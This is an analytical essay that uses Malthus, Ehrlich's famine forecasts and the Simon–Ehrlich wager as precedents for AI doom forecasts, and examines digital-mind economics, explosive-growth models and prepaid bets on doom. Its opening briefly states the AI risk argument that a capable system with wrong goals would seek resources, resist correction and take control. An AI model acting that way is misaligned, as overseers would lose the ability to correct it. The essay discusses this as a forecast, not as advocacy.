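# Malthus, The Population Bomb and the Simon–Ehrlich wager as precedents for AI doom forecasts

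## The famine forecasts of Malthus and Ehrlich, and what happened

An AI doom forecast is a prediction that advanced AI will probably kill all or most people, or permanently take control from them. The usual argument is that companies will build systems far more capable than humans before anyone knows how to give those systems reliable goals. A capable system with the wrong goals, the argument goes, would seek resources and resist correction, since both help with almost any goal. Sceptics often respond by citing two older alarms. Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman and economist, argued in 1798 that population must always press against the food supply. The Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich (1968), in *The Population Bomb*, forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Both men argued from exponential growth and persuaded many educated people, but the world then became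 more populous and better fed.

### Malthus's ratios

Malthus wrote *An Essay on the Principle of Population* against William Godwin and the Marquis de Condorcet, two writers who expected reason and science to perfect human society. He thought population growth would prevent this because food production could not keep up. In the United States, where land was plentiful and people married young, population had doubled in 25 years, and he took that as the rate for a population that nothing holds back. He assumed that every 25 years farmers could add an amount of food equal to the whole of present output, which he considered more than generous. On these assumptions, population grows as 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 while food grows as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. After nine periods, or 225 years, the ratio of population to food is 512 to 10, so each person has about a fiftieth of the original ration. After three centuries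 it is 4,096 to 13.

Malthus did not expect population and food ever to reach such ratios, because nobody could live at them. He meant the calculation to prove that something must always be holding population down. What he called the preventive check reduces births, because people who foresee that they cannot support a family put off marriage. The positive check raises deaths, mostly through hunger, disease and neglect among the poor, with outright famine coming last. In 1798 he thought that nearly all of this amounted to misery or vice. His second edition, in 1803, added "moral restraint", meaning late marriage and chastity before it, which softened the conclusion a good deal.

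Malthus thought the checks on population worked partly through wages. He imagined a country that feeds seven million people comfortably. If the population grows to seven and a half or eight million before the harvest grows, the same food must be divided among more people. More labourers compete for the same work, so wages fall while food prices rise. The poor marry later and more of their children die, so the population stops growing. Because labour is now cheap, farmers hire more workers, plough new land and manure the old. The food supply catches up, life becomes tolerable again, and people go back to marrying young. Wages fluctuate around the level at which the population holds steady. Economists call this the Malthusian trap, in which population growth absorbs every gain in output and keeps living standards near subsistence.

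Malthus therefore set no date for a catastrophe. The historian Derek Hoff, writing in The Conversation, gives the common version of the theory, in which population growth overwhelms farming and brings on wars, famines and societal collapse. The *Essay* is less dramatic but in a way gloomier. Malthus held that the time when numbers exceed the means of subsistence "has long since arrived", and that periodic misery would continue as long as human nature stayed the same. He was largely right about the past, but his forecast failed.

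### How the trap held, and how it opened

The modern version of the model needs only two assumptions. The first is that land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less output than the one before, and income per person falls as population rises. The second is that births exceed deaths whenever income is above some subsistence level. An invention therefore raises income only for a while, because more children survive and the population grows until income is back where it started. Growth in income per person is the growth of output minus the growth of population, and for most of history population could easily grow as fast as output. Ehrlich used estimates of about five million people in 6000 BC and 500 million around AD 1650, which imply growth of roughly 0.06 percent a year. A farming population with food to spare can grow by 1 or 2 percent a year, and pre-industrial technology improved far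 too slowly to raise output faster than that.

The plague offers a rough test of Malthus's model. It killed between a third and a half of the English in 1348 and 1349, and labourers' wages, adjusted for prices, rose over the following century to perhaps double their earlier level. Population growth pushed them back down in the sixteenth century. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (2011), by Quamrul Ashraf and Oded Galor, found that countries with better land or an earlier start in farming had denser populations in 1500 but no clear advantage in income per person, as the model implies. However, income figures for 1500 are little better than educated guesses.

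Within a few decades of the *Essay*, output in Britain began to grow faster than the population could. The population of Great Britain rose from about 10.5 million in the 1801 census to 37 million in 1901. Wages more than doubled, when on Malthus's account they should have collapsed, thanks to coal and machinery at home and cheap grain from overseas.

Faster output growth alone would have left the escape fragile. If people had kept having more surviving children as their incomes rose, output would have had to outgrow the population indefinitely. The escape became secure because richer people chose smaller families, the opposite of the model's assumption. Ehrlich himself described this "demographic transition", in which children in an industrial society stop being useful farm hands and become expensive to raise and educate. He doubted that it would reach poor countries in time, but it has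 now reached most of the world. Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died*, a hostile obituary in the libertarian magazine, notes that fertility is below the replacement rate of 2.1 births per woman in over half of all countries, which hold more than two-thirds of the world's people.

### Could the trap return for digital minds?

Humans escaped the trap Malthus described partly because children take almost twenty years to become workers and prosperous parents want few of them. Neither has to be true of digital minds, which are AI systems or emulated human brains that run as software and so can be copied. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, worked through the case of emulated brains in *The Age of Em* (2016). Once a skilled engineer exists as software, a firm that wants a thousand more can copy the file. Competition between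 the copies then pushes their wage down towards the cost of the hardware and energy needed to run each one. Hanson expected such an economy to double in size every month or so, but he expected most emulations to earn little more than subsistence.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar argument about digital workers in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), which he wrote with Carl Shulman, extends the argument to politics. If every new mind were entitled to a basic income or a vote, whoever made copies fastest could use up the money for basic incomes or win the election.

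An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose a firm starts with 1,000 copies that each earn $100,000 a year, the copies double every month, and the output available to pay them doubles over the year. Twelve doublings multiply the copies by 4,096, the same multiple Malthus calculated for three centuries of population growth. Output per copy falls to 2/4,096 of its starting value, or about $49. In practice the process would stop earlier, because nobody gains by making another copy once pay falls to the cost of running one. If that cost is $1,000 a year, pay reaches it a little after seven months, when there are about 150 times as many copies as at the start. After that, the number of copies can grow only as fast as output rises or running costs fall.

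The example holds output fixed, but extra workers would add to it. That would delay the fall in pay, but prevent it only if output grew as fast as the number of copies. Even if the economy doubled in a year, many times faster than any large economy has ever grown, the copies would still be poor. The surplus would go to whoever owned the chips and the land. Humans who live on wages would be competing with workers who can get by on $1,000 a year. This scenario doesn't require anyone to be killed or overthrown, so it is a separate worry from AI doom, and Hanson thinks that emulations on subsistence pay might find their lives well worth living.

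The main objection is that nobody has to copy a digital mind. A legislature could require a licence for each copy, or require anyone who makes a mind to give it an income. The owner of a valuable model has a reason to limit copies, as a monopolist would, to keep the price high. Digital minds might themselves prefer not to create thousands of rivals with identical skills, much as couples in most countries have chosen to have fewer children without being legally required to.

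The obvious reply is that selection favors lineages that copy themselves. If 99 lineages out of 100 refuse to copy and the last one doubles every month, its members are a majority of the population within seven months. So restraint has to cover almost everyone, including the owners who would gain the most from copying. Laws seem more likely to achieve this than preferences, because copies need advanced chips, and governments can regulate the handful of companies that make them. The Malthusian argument is sound about how free copying under competition would affect pay, but whether governments will allow free copying is a political question outside the model.

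### What Ehrlich forecast

Malthus described a permanent condition, whereas Ehrlich gave dates for his forecasts. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation*, Ehrlich drafted *The Population Bomb* in about three weeks from his lecture notes, and hardly anyone noticed when it came out in May 1968. Hoff, in The Conversation, reports that the book went on to sell more than two million copies and that Ehrlich appeared on *The Tonight Show* over twenty times.

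*The Population Bomb* starts its argument with death rates, which medicine and insecticides had cut within a few years in poor countries while birth rates stayed high. In Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, the death rate fell from 22 per thousand in 1945 to ten in 1954, largely because DDT killed the mosquitoes that carry malaria. World population was doubling about every 37 years, and the populations of many poor countries were doubling every 20 to 35. A country whose population doubles in 25 years must also double its food, roads, power and doctors in that time to keep living standards from falling. Ehrlich believed that food production in poor countries had already fallen behind population growth around 1958. In 1966, after bad harvests, the world gained 70 million people but produced no extra food, and the United States sent a quarter of its wheat crop to India. He concluded that population growth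 could end only through fewer births or a "death rate solution", meaning more deaths.

The best-known forecasts are in the prologue, where Ehrlich wrote that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death" whatever crash programmes anyone started, and that "nothing can prevent a substantial increase in the world death rate". Later in the book he was a little more careful. He wrote that the misery of 1968 would continue for perhaps two decades if the optimists were right, and that massive famines would come "possibly in the early 1970's, certainly by the early 1980's" if the pessimists were. He thought most of the evidence favoured the pessimists. He also expected that, if trends continued, the United States would be "dying of thirst" by 1984, when it would need 600 billion gallons of water a day, compared with 360 billion in the late 1960s.

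The statement that India could not possibly feed 200 million more people by 1980 comes from Raymond Ewell, an expert whom Ehrlich quoted with approval, though critics often attribute it to Ehrlich. Ehrlich himself added that he had yet to meet anyone familiar with the situation who thought India would be self-sufficient in food by 1971, "if ever".

The second chapter contains the book's most lurid material, three scenarios that Ehrlich called "just possibilities, not predictions". In one, a war over Thailand leads China to detonate five nuclear devices off the American West Coast in 1973, and the fallout kills more than 100 million Americans. Another ends in general nuclear war in 1980, with cockroaches as the most intelligent survivors. In the third and most optimistic, as many as half a billion people starve before the rich countries organise a recovery. Ehrlich put that at a fifth of the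 world's population, although elsewhere in the book the same number is one person in seven.

Ehrlich's disclaimer covers the hypothetical details of his scenarios, such as the Thai war and the cockroaches, so it would be unfair to score those as failed forecasts. But he did forecast mass famine, which occurs in all three scenarios. In the same passage as the disclaimer, he wrote that the scenarios describe the kinds of disaster that "will occur" in the coming "famine decades", and he challenged readers to invent a more hopeful story than the third.

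### The record

According to Our World in Data (2025), famines commonly killed more than ten million people a decade in the late 1800s and the first half of the 1900s, and did so again around 1960, when Mao's Great Leap Forward produced the deadliest famine in history. Since then the toll has dropped to about one to two million a decade. The World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality* puts the total from 1870 to 1970 at about 130 million. Ehrlich was forecasting more famine deaths in ten years than the world had suffered in the previous hundred, including those in China.

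Large famines did occur after 1968, in countries including Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Cambodia, so the vaguest prediction in *The Population Bomb*, that there would be famines, came true. Millions of people died in famines over the 1970s, and war or government policy played a large part in most of those deaths.

These counts are incomplete. Our World in Data's *Famines and the deaths in them* (2025) includes only famines that killed at least 100,000 people. World Peace Foundation's *Famine Datasets Methodological Annex* (2025) notes a remarkable lack of studies of famine mortality between the 1960s and the 1990s, above all in Africa. But deaths on the scale Ehrlich had in mind would have shown up despite these gaps. Two hundred million extra deaths over the 1970s, in a world of about four billion, would have added about five deaths per thousand people to the annual death rate. Instead, the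 rate fell during the 1970s, and figures in Reason show an overall decline from 12 per thousand in 1968 to 8 in 2023.

Ehrlich was more accurate about chronic hunger, which kills far more people than famine does. He cited an estimate that 3.5 million people, mostly children, would starve in 1968. Hoff's figure for half a century later, in The Conversation, is about 8,500 young children dying from malnutrition every day, or roughly 3.1 million a year. The two estimates may not measure quite the same thing, but the number of deaths seems to have changed little. The population was much larger by then, however, and Ehrlich had called the 1968 number "a mere handful" compared with what was coming within a decade or so.

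The broader measures all contradicted Ehrlich's forecasts. Reason reports that world population grew from 3.5 billion in 1968 to 8.3 billion, while calories per person rose by more than a third since the 1960s. The obituary also gives a fall in undernourishment in developing countries from 37 percent around 1970 to 8.2 percent in 2024, but the second figure covers the whole world, including rich countries, so the comparison overstates a real improvement. Ehrlich had also forecast thirst in the United States in 1984, but the country was drawing around 400 billion gallons of water a day in the mid-1980s, and drew less in later decades.

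Ehrlich and his sources chose India as their test case. Its population grew by roughly 175 million between 1967 and 1980, not far short of Ewell's 200 million. Indian farmers harvested 11.4 million tonnes of wheat in 1967 and nearly 32 million in 1980, a drought year. Total grain production grew much more slowly, from about 95 million tonnes in 1967–68 to 132 million in 1978–79, only a little faster than population. India had few calories to spare, and after poor monsoons in the mid-1970s it again imported several million tonnes of grain a year. By the end of the decade it was feeding itself and had enough grain in reserve to get through the drought without a famine.

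Wheat did so well because of the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yield grain varieties, fertiliser and irrigation in poor countries from the 1960s. Traditional wheat grows tall, and heavy fertilising makes its ears too heavy for the stalk, so the plant falls over. Norman Borlaug, an American plant breeder working in Mexico, used dwarfing genes from Japanese wheat to breed a short, stiff plant that could carry the extra grain. Breeders in the Philippines did much the same for rice.

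The Green Revolution was under way before *The Population Bomb* appeared. The Rockefeller Foundation started its Mexican programme in 1943. The International Rice Research Institute opened in 1960 and released its best-known variety in 1966, the year India imported 18,000 tonnes of Mexican seed wheat. The phrase "Green Revolution" dates from March 1968, two months before the book. When the paperback went on sale that May, Indian farmers were finishing a harvest of 16.5 million tonnes of wheat, about a third above the previous record. Ehrlich's warning therefore cannot have prompted the programmes that proved it wrong, although older worries about population and hunger helped motivate their funders.

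Ehrlich also knew about the new seeds, and called them the programme with the "highest potential for reducing the scale of the coming famines". He reported that farmers had planted an estimated 16 million acres of them in the 1967–68 season, that the area might double within a year, and that yields could at least double under good conditions. But he also listed obstacles: irrigated land was limited, farmers lacked credit, prices might fall, and an unknown disease could sweep through vast fields of a single variety. These objections were sensible, and most came from agricultural experts. He thought it wise to accept the pessimistic estimates until the seeds had proved successful, but those estimates were out of date almost as soon as he published them.

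His fallback argument was that no increase in food could do more than "delay the day of reckoning" unless population growth slowed. Borlaug agreed. Accepting the Nobel Peace Prize in 1970, he described the Green Revolution as a breathing space and warned that it would be wasted if population kept growing at the same rate. World population growth has since slowed, from a peak of a little over 2 percent a year in the 1960s to below 1 percent now.

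## The Simon–Ehrlich wager and what it shows

Ehrlich expected a growing population to run short of metals and fuels as well as food. In 1980 he bet on this against Julian Simon, an American economist who believed that population growth makes resources more plentiful in the long run. Simon won, and people who distrust forecasts of doom have cited the result ever since.

### The terms and the result

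Simon complained that Ehrlich suffered no consequences for being wrong. Ehrlich had said in 1969 that he would take "even money that England will not exist in the year 2000". In *Social Science Quarterly* in 1980, Simon offered to take that bet or, more realistically, to stake $10,000 that raw materials would not get more expensive in the long run. Anyone who accepted could choose any date more than a year away and any raw material, including grain and oil, as long as no government controlled its price. Ehrlich accepted with two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren. They chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and a period of ten years. Simon then cut the stake to $1,000, and Ehrlich's group complained, according to Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy, who defend Simon in an article on HumanProgress, a website of the libertarian Cato Institute.

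Under the contract of 29 September 1980, Ehrlich's group bought $200 worth of each metal on paper. Ten years later, the two sides would price the same quantities again, adjusting for inflation. If the total had risen above $1,000, Simon would pay the difference, and if it had fallen, Ehrlich's group would pay. Another clause cancelled the bet if the United States was at war when it fell due. This clause nearly applied, because by September 1990 American troops were in Saudi Arabia facing the Iraqi army, but the fighting did not start until January.

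Ehrlich's group could lose at most $1,000, because a price cannot fall below zero, but Simon's possible loss had no limit. If real prices had tripled, he would have owed $2,000. Emmett and Grabowski, in *Better lucky than good* (2022), compare his position to a short sale, in which an investor sells a borrowed asset and must later buy it back at whatever it then costs. Simon accepted that risk and also let his opponents choose the assets, which suggests that he was very confident.

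The real prices of all five metals fell, and in October 1990 Ehrlich mailed Simon a cheque for $576.07. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025), by Hannah Ritchie, follows the usual method of subtracting $576 from $1,000, which implies that the basket fell to about $424, a drop of 58 percent. But this is hard to reconcile with Ritchie's own figures for the individual metals, in which tin and tungsten fell by more than 60 percent, copper by about 20 percent, and nickel and chromium only slightly, for an average closer to a third. Ehrlich probably paid in 1990 dollars. Consumer prices had risen by 58 percent over the decade, so his cheque was worth about $365 in 1980 dollars. The basket would then have fallen to about $635, which matches the 36 percent drop that Pooley and Tupy report and is still a comfortable win for Simon.

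Many things besides population affected the price of tin. High prices in the 1970s had encouraged new mines in the Brazilian Amazon, and manufacturers had switched to aluminium and plastic packaging. A cartel of producing and consuming countries kept the price up by buying surplus tin, but it ran out of money in October 1985, and tin lost more than half its value within months. Simon's theory predicted the new mines and the substitutes, but not the cartel's collapse before September 1990.

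### Was Simon lucky?

In *Luck or skill?*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) reran the bet from every possible starting year to test whether Simon had been lucky. They used US Geological Survey prices for the five metals from 1900 to 2008, adjusted for consumer price inflation, and started each bet with an equal value of each metal. Ehrlich would have won 61 of the 99 ten-year bets and 50 of the 84 bets that ran for 25 years. The decade he and Simon actually bet on was among the 15 worst for him.

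These counts are weaker evidence than they look, because the bets overlap. A bet that starts in 1980 shares nine of its ten years with one that starts in 1981, so a single boom can win Ehrlich several bets in a row. If the 99 bets were independent, 61 wins would be unlikely to arise by chance, since a fair coin gives at least 61 heads in 99 flips less than 2 percent of the time. But 109 years contain only ten decades that don't overlap, and a fair coin gives at least six heads in ten flips 38 percent of the time.

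The size of Ehrlich's winnings is also evidence against a steady rise in scarcity. In the rerun bets, his average gain was 12.8 percent over ten years and 15 percent over 25. If metal prices had kept rising at the ten-year rate, the 25-year gain would have been about 35 percent. Averaging percentage changes also favors whoever bets on a rise. For example, a price that doubles and then halves is back where it started, but the average of the two changes, +100 percent and −50 percent, is +25 percent.

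In *More evidence that Julian Simon was lucky in the Simon-Ehrlich bet* (2022), Emmett and Grabowski simulated the bet many times. Simon won 37 percent of the simulated bets and Ehrlich won 63 percent. A simulation can produce any number of decades, but its price behavior has to be estimated from the same century of data. They also found that Ehrlich would still have lost the 1980 bet with a more diversified basket, although it might have saved him a few hundred dollars.

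Pooley and Tupy replied to an earlier draft of Kiel and colleagues' paper by changing the measure. They divided each metal's price by the hourly pay of blue-collar workers to get the working time needed to buy it. On this measure, HumanProgress reports, Simon wins 54.2 percent of 110 ten-year bets between 1900 and 2019. (The count must be slightly off, because no whole number out of 110 gives 54.2 percent.) They then applied the war clause, dropping every bet that fell due while the United States was fighting. Simon wins 69.9 percent of the remaining 73 bets.

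Working time is a sensible measure of what people can afford, but the two men didn't bet on it, and it makes Simon's side of the bet much easier to win. Between 1900 and 2019, the dollar price of the basket rose about thirtyfold, as did consumer prices, while blue-collar pay rose more than 230-fold. Higher wages therefore account for nearly all of the 87 percent fall that Pooley and Tupy find in the basket's working-time price. Their choice of war years is also debatable because it includes the War on Terror, and Chinese demand contributed much more to the metals boom of the 2000s than American military operations did.

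Ritchie compared each metal's price at the start and end of every calendar decade since 1900 and found that Simon and Ehrlich would each have won about half the bets. She still sides with Simon, because both men were arguing about the long run, and real prices have hardly changed since 1900 even though the world now mines 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel. If population growth were exhausting these metals, that much extra mining should have made them far more expensive by now.

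Later end dates give mixed results. The Economist's *The revenge of Malthus* (2011) pointed out that the basket cost more in real terms in 2011 than in 1980, so Ehrlich would have won a 31-year bet. Kirchner's *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, which leaves out tungsten, finds that only copper and chromium were above their 1980 prices in 2024.

Lawn (2010), in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet*, makes the more basic objection that prices show how scarce one resource is relative to others and cannot show whether resources as a whole are running out. The objection is partly right, since a real price only compares metals with other goods. However, mine owners who expected a shortage would hold back ore to sell later at a higher price, which would raise prices today. A century of flat prices suggests that mine owners, who had the most money at stake, never expected the metals to run out, though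 they could have been wrong.

The wager is therefore weak evidence about scarcity, and the long price record is much better. Neither bears directly on famine. Simon's offer had included grain, but Ehrlich's group left it out and bet only on metals. If metal prices had soared in the 1980s, Ehrlich would have won the bet, but his forecast of mass starvation in the 1970s would still have been wrong.

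### The bet that Simon refused

In May 1995 Simon issued a new challenge in the San Francisco Chronicle. According to The Scientist's *Notebook*, he offered to bet on "any trend pertaining to material human welfare". Three days later Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered $1,000 on each of 15 trends they expected to worsen between 1994 and 2004. *The Simon-Ehrlich Rematch*, by the economist Bryan Caplan, gives the full list, which includes higher temperatures, more carbon dioxide, more sulphur dioxide from Asia, fewer species, less rainforest, less cropland and firewood per person, more AIDS deaths and a wider gap between the richest and poorest tenths of humanity.

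Simon turned them down. *The Simon-Ehrlich bet* (Collins, 2011) quotes an interview in which he said it was as if he had predicted better performances at the next Olympics and his opponents wanted to bet on "the conditions of the track". He wanted to bet on direct measures of welfare such as life expectancy, food and illness.

Simon would have lost most of the 15 bets. Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak (2021), in *Care to Wager Again?*, checked each trend and gave eleven to Ehrlich and Schneider and one to Simon, with three too uncertain to call. When they extended the period to the most recent data, the score became nine to three. AIDS deaths, for example, rose until the mid-2000s and then fell steeply.

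Desrochers and colleagues nevertheless think the outcome largely favours Simon, because many of the measures were hard to pin down or had little to do with human welfare. The clearest case is cropland per person, which falls whenever population grows faster than farmland. Simon expected it to fall because farmers were learning to grow more on each acre. He would have done well on the measures he preferred. Life expectancy was 66.1 years in 1994, and it was 2.6 years higher a decade later and 6.5 years higher by 2018. Food per person also increased, and he would have lost only on skin cancer.

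The objection works less well for carbon dioxide and temperature. Their harms build up over decades, so rising life expectancy in 2004 is little evidence about them. Collins adds that athletes can break records on a bad track and still run slower than they would have on a good one. Simon had also invited the challenge by claiming that every measure of "material and environmental welfare" had improved.

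In *Truth Serum*, Caplan argues that a bet is informative because both sides agree beforehand that the measure is fair. On that view, the score of eleven to one is not a defeat for Simon, because he never accepted the terms. It does show that he had some idea of which environmental trends were getting worse.

Ehrlich drew a different lesson. Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet* (2026), written by a friend of thirty years, reports that he admitted he had not understood in 1980 how strongly markets push down commodity prices. Ehrlich also came to stress that copper has owners and a price, while a stable climate has neither. People can make money by finding more copper when it gets scarce, but nobody earns anything by restoring the climate unless a government puts a price on emissions, so Simon's reasoning does not carry over to the climate.

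Simon did lose a resource bet. In 1996 he wagered $1,000 with David South, a forestry professor at Auburn University, that the real price of timber would fall over five years. The price rose, and Simon paid in 1997, four years early.

### The theory behind Simon's confidence

Simon accepted that shortages happen. In *Resources and Population* (1996), he describes how more people with higher incomes want more of a material, which raises its price. The high price makes it worth looking for new deposits and substitutes, and although most searchers fail, a few succeed. People also use less of the material and recycle more of it. Few economists would dispute any of this, but Simon also claimed that the price usually ends up lower than before the shortage, so that people are better off for having had the problem.

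His reason was that the searchers produce knowledge, which outlasts the shortage and which anyone can use. In *The Ultimate Resource*, he also argues that people want what copper does, such as carrying a signal, rather than copper itself. A telephone company that replaces copper wire with glass fibre has in effect found a new supply. A larger population causes more shortages but also has more people to solve them, provided they are free to trade and can keep what they earn. Past searches have mostly succeeded, but the theory's weakness is that it doesn't guarantee the next one will succeed in time.

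In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer turned the link between people and ideas into a formal model, in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. It combines Malthus's account of population with Simon's account of invention, and needs only two equations:

P = (A / s)^(1/(1 − a))

growth rate of A = g × P

In the Malthusian equation, P is population, A is the level of technology and s is subsistence income. The number a is positive but below 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less output than the last. As in any Malthusian trap, better technology eventually supports more people at the same income. In the equation for ideas, each person has the same small chance, g, of inventing something that everyone can use, so twice as many people improve technology twice as fast.

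Together the equations imply that the growth rate of population is proportional to its size. In Kremer's model, a population growing at 0.1 percent a year takes 500 years to double. By then it is growing at 0.2 percent a year, so the next doubling takes 250 years and the one after that 125. Infinitely many doublings fit into 1,000 years, at which point population would be infinite. Under exponential growth, the doubling time is constant.

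Kremer found that world population had roughly followed this pattern from prehistory until about 1960. He also used a natural experiment. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off Eurasia and Africa, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster. By 1500 their technology and population density did rank in order of size, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. But five regions are a small sample, and the early population figures are mostly guesswork.

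The acceleration stopped when richer people began to have fewer children. Better technology then raised incomes without adding many people, so the Malthusian equation no longer held and growth in the number of potential inventors stopped speeding up. Output per person in the leading economies has since grown fairly steadily, at about 2 percent a year.

### Counting AI systems as researchers

Forecasts of explosive growth (many times today's rate, such as 15 or 30 percent a year) restore the feedback by counting AI systems as researchers. Tom Davidson set out the argument in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). A richer economy can build more chips and run more AI researchers on them, who produce more ideas and make the economy richer still. Falling fertility does not interrupt this loop, because firms can copy the researchers. If firms copy them freely, even the Malthusian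 equation may hold again, with digital minds as the population.

The main theoretical objection is that ideas get harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues showed in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping computer chips improving at the usual pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Kremer's simplest model leaves this out. Suppose each doubling of technology takes four times as much research as the last. If every doubling lets the economy run eight times as many AI researchers, the next one takes half as long, and growth explodes. If it only lets the economy run twice as many, the next doubling takes twice as long, and growth slows down. So the feedback alone doesn't guarantee an explosion. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson thought acceleration was plausible for AI software,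 based on existing estimates, which are rough.

Physical bottlenecks are a separate problem. If thinking takes up half the time of a research project and experiments the other half, even infinitely fast thinking only doubles the pace. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked for such a limit in data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. In one version of their model, extra researchers could easily make up for a shortage of computing power, but in another, which allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, they could not. The question is still open, because the data cover only four companies and the two versions contradict each other.

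In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti modeled production across the whole economy as a chain of tasks in which the slowest limits output. They based the model on how automation had affected growth in the past. Growth speeds up in their projection, but output is only 4 percent higher in 2040, and 19 percent higher in 2060, than it would have been without the acceleration. People who expect AI and robots to take over nearly every task within a decade or two would reject the model's use of the historical pace of automation. Once machines can do every task, human workers no longer limit output, and the limit becomes how fast factories, power plants and chips can be built.

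Simon would presumably have said that a bottleneck raises the price of whatever is scarce, which rewards people for finding ways around it. That seems right, and AI systems could help find them. But a chip factory takes years to build, and an economy growing at 30 percent a year doubles in less than three years, so new supply might not keep up.

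## Bets on AI progress and on the end of the world

Ehrlich's group could have collected its winnings if metals had become scarce, but someone who bets that AI will kill everyone can't, because nobody would be left to pay or be paid. A pessimist therefore has no reason to accept an ordinary bet on extinction at any odds. People who want to bet on AI doom forecasts have gotten around this by having the optimist pay in advance, or by betting on something that should happen earlier, such as a benchmark score or a jump in economic growth.

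### The prepaid bet

In a prepaid bet, the optimist pays first and the pessimist repays with a premium if the world survives. In the best-known example, from January 2017, Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Under the terms Caplan published, he wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface. He would therefore win even if AI systems took permanent control of the planet, which most people would call doom, as long as they left some people alive.

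The terms imply a break-even probability of doom. Let p be the probability that the world ends first, r the real interest rate and T the number of years to run. Yudkowsky gets $100 now and, with probability 1 − p, owes $200 in T years, which is equivalent to owing 200/(1 + r)^T today. He breaks even when

100 = (1 − p) × 200/(1 + r)^T, or p = 1 − (1 + r)^T / 2

At 2 percent interest over 13 years, the break-even probability p is about 35 percent. On its face, the bet implies that Yudkowsky thought doom by 2030 was more likely than that and Caplan thought it less likely.

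The formula assumes that Yudkowsky spends the money before the world ends. If he leaves the $100 in the bank at 2 percent, he'll have about $129 in 2030 when he owes $200, and if the world ends he'll have gained nothing. If Caplan had saved his $100 until 2030 instead of betting it, doom would have made it worthless too. The bet is therefore better for him than saving, however likely doom is, provided Yudkowsky pays. Caplan described it as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5 percent, the rate at which $100 doubles in 13 years.

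The economist Scott Sumner asked in a comment how this differed from any other loan, since nobody repays a mortgage after the world ends either. Financially, there is little difference. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed from a bank at 3 percent above inflation, he would have owed $147 in 2030 instead of $200, and nothing if the world had ended. The bank would have been cheaper whatever he believed about AI. Someone paying 6 percent above inflation on a credit card would have saved money by taking Caplan's offer, even if they thought doom was impossible.

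Default risk makes these bets an even less clear signal of what people believe. If Caplan had thought there was an 80 percent chance that Yudkowsky would pay up in a surviving world, his break-even would have fallen from 35 percent to about 19 percent. An optimist who turns down such a bet may therefore only be worried about getting paid. Another commenter, Ted Sanders, thought the most important question was whether both men would remember the bet and settle it. The risk is greatest with the most sincere pessimists, because they have the least reason to save for 2030.

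Yudkowsky had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one against the Go program AlphaGo and one against Donald Trump, while Caplan kept winning his. He asked Caplan to bet on the world's survival in the joking hope that Caplan would win again. He wrote that the bet "does not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance on my part", though he added that survival to 2030 had seemed like the most he could reasonably ask for.

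Yudkowsky had made similar bets before. *Bets registry*, a list on the forum LessWrong, includes one from 2012 in which he received $100 and stands to owe $200, adjusted for inflation, in 2112. The implied interest rate is 0.7 percent a year, a cheap loan even for someone with no fear of doom. A bet from 2008 is closer to the real disagreement because it concerns what an unaligned superintelligence would do. A reader paid Yudkowsky $10, and he will owe $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone builds such a system and the world survives it. Ignoring interest, he expects to gain only if he puts the chance of that combination below 1 percent. The bet has no deadline, so he can't lose it because AI progress is slow.

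### Colbourn's bets, and the argument from borrowing

Greg Colbourn, a supporter of the campaign group PauseAI, has made prepaid bets on much harsher terms. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Vasco Grilo (2024) describes sending €10,000 to PauseAI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe €20,000, adjusted for inflation, in January 2028. Grilo, who put the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million a year, wanted the profit for animal welfare charities. He assumed that he could otherwise earn 5 percent a year in shares, and calculated that the bet was worth making if he could expect at least 60 percent of the repayment. This is the same formula with a higher interest rate, and the bet breaks even when the combined probability of doom and default is 40 percent.

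For Colbourn, the bet amounts to borrowing at about 21 percent a year above inflation. A commenter, Zach Stein-Perlman, pointed out that Colbourn could do better by borrowing €10,000 elsewhere and repaying about €15,000 four years later. Colbourn replied that he couldn't get a bank loan because he had no stable income. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at around 10 percent, but the rate might rise and he might lose his collateral. But his main motive was to show that he meant what he said. He also believed that money for PauseAI in 2024 would do more than twice as much good as the same money in 2028, and that his risky investments would more than double if the world survived.

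He thought there was roughly an even chance that doom would come before the repayment was due, which is close to the break-even probability of 46 percent that the formula gives at 2 percent interest. But he would probably have accepted at a lower probability for the publicity, so the bet is better evidence that he was serious than of his exact odds.

Colbourn said he was willing to bet up to $250,000, and several people wanted to take the other side, but they struggled to find a way to guarantee payment. He considered offering his house as security and heard that a court probably wouldn't enforce the contract. Yudkowsky pointed out that if Colbourn had to lock up €20,000 to receive €10,000, he could instead give €10,000 of his own money to PauseAI and keep the rest. A pessimist who has to put up enough security to guarantee payment therefore loses most of the reason to bet.

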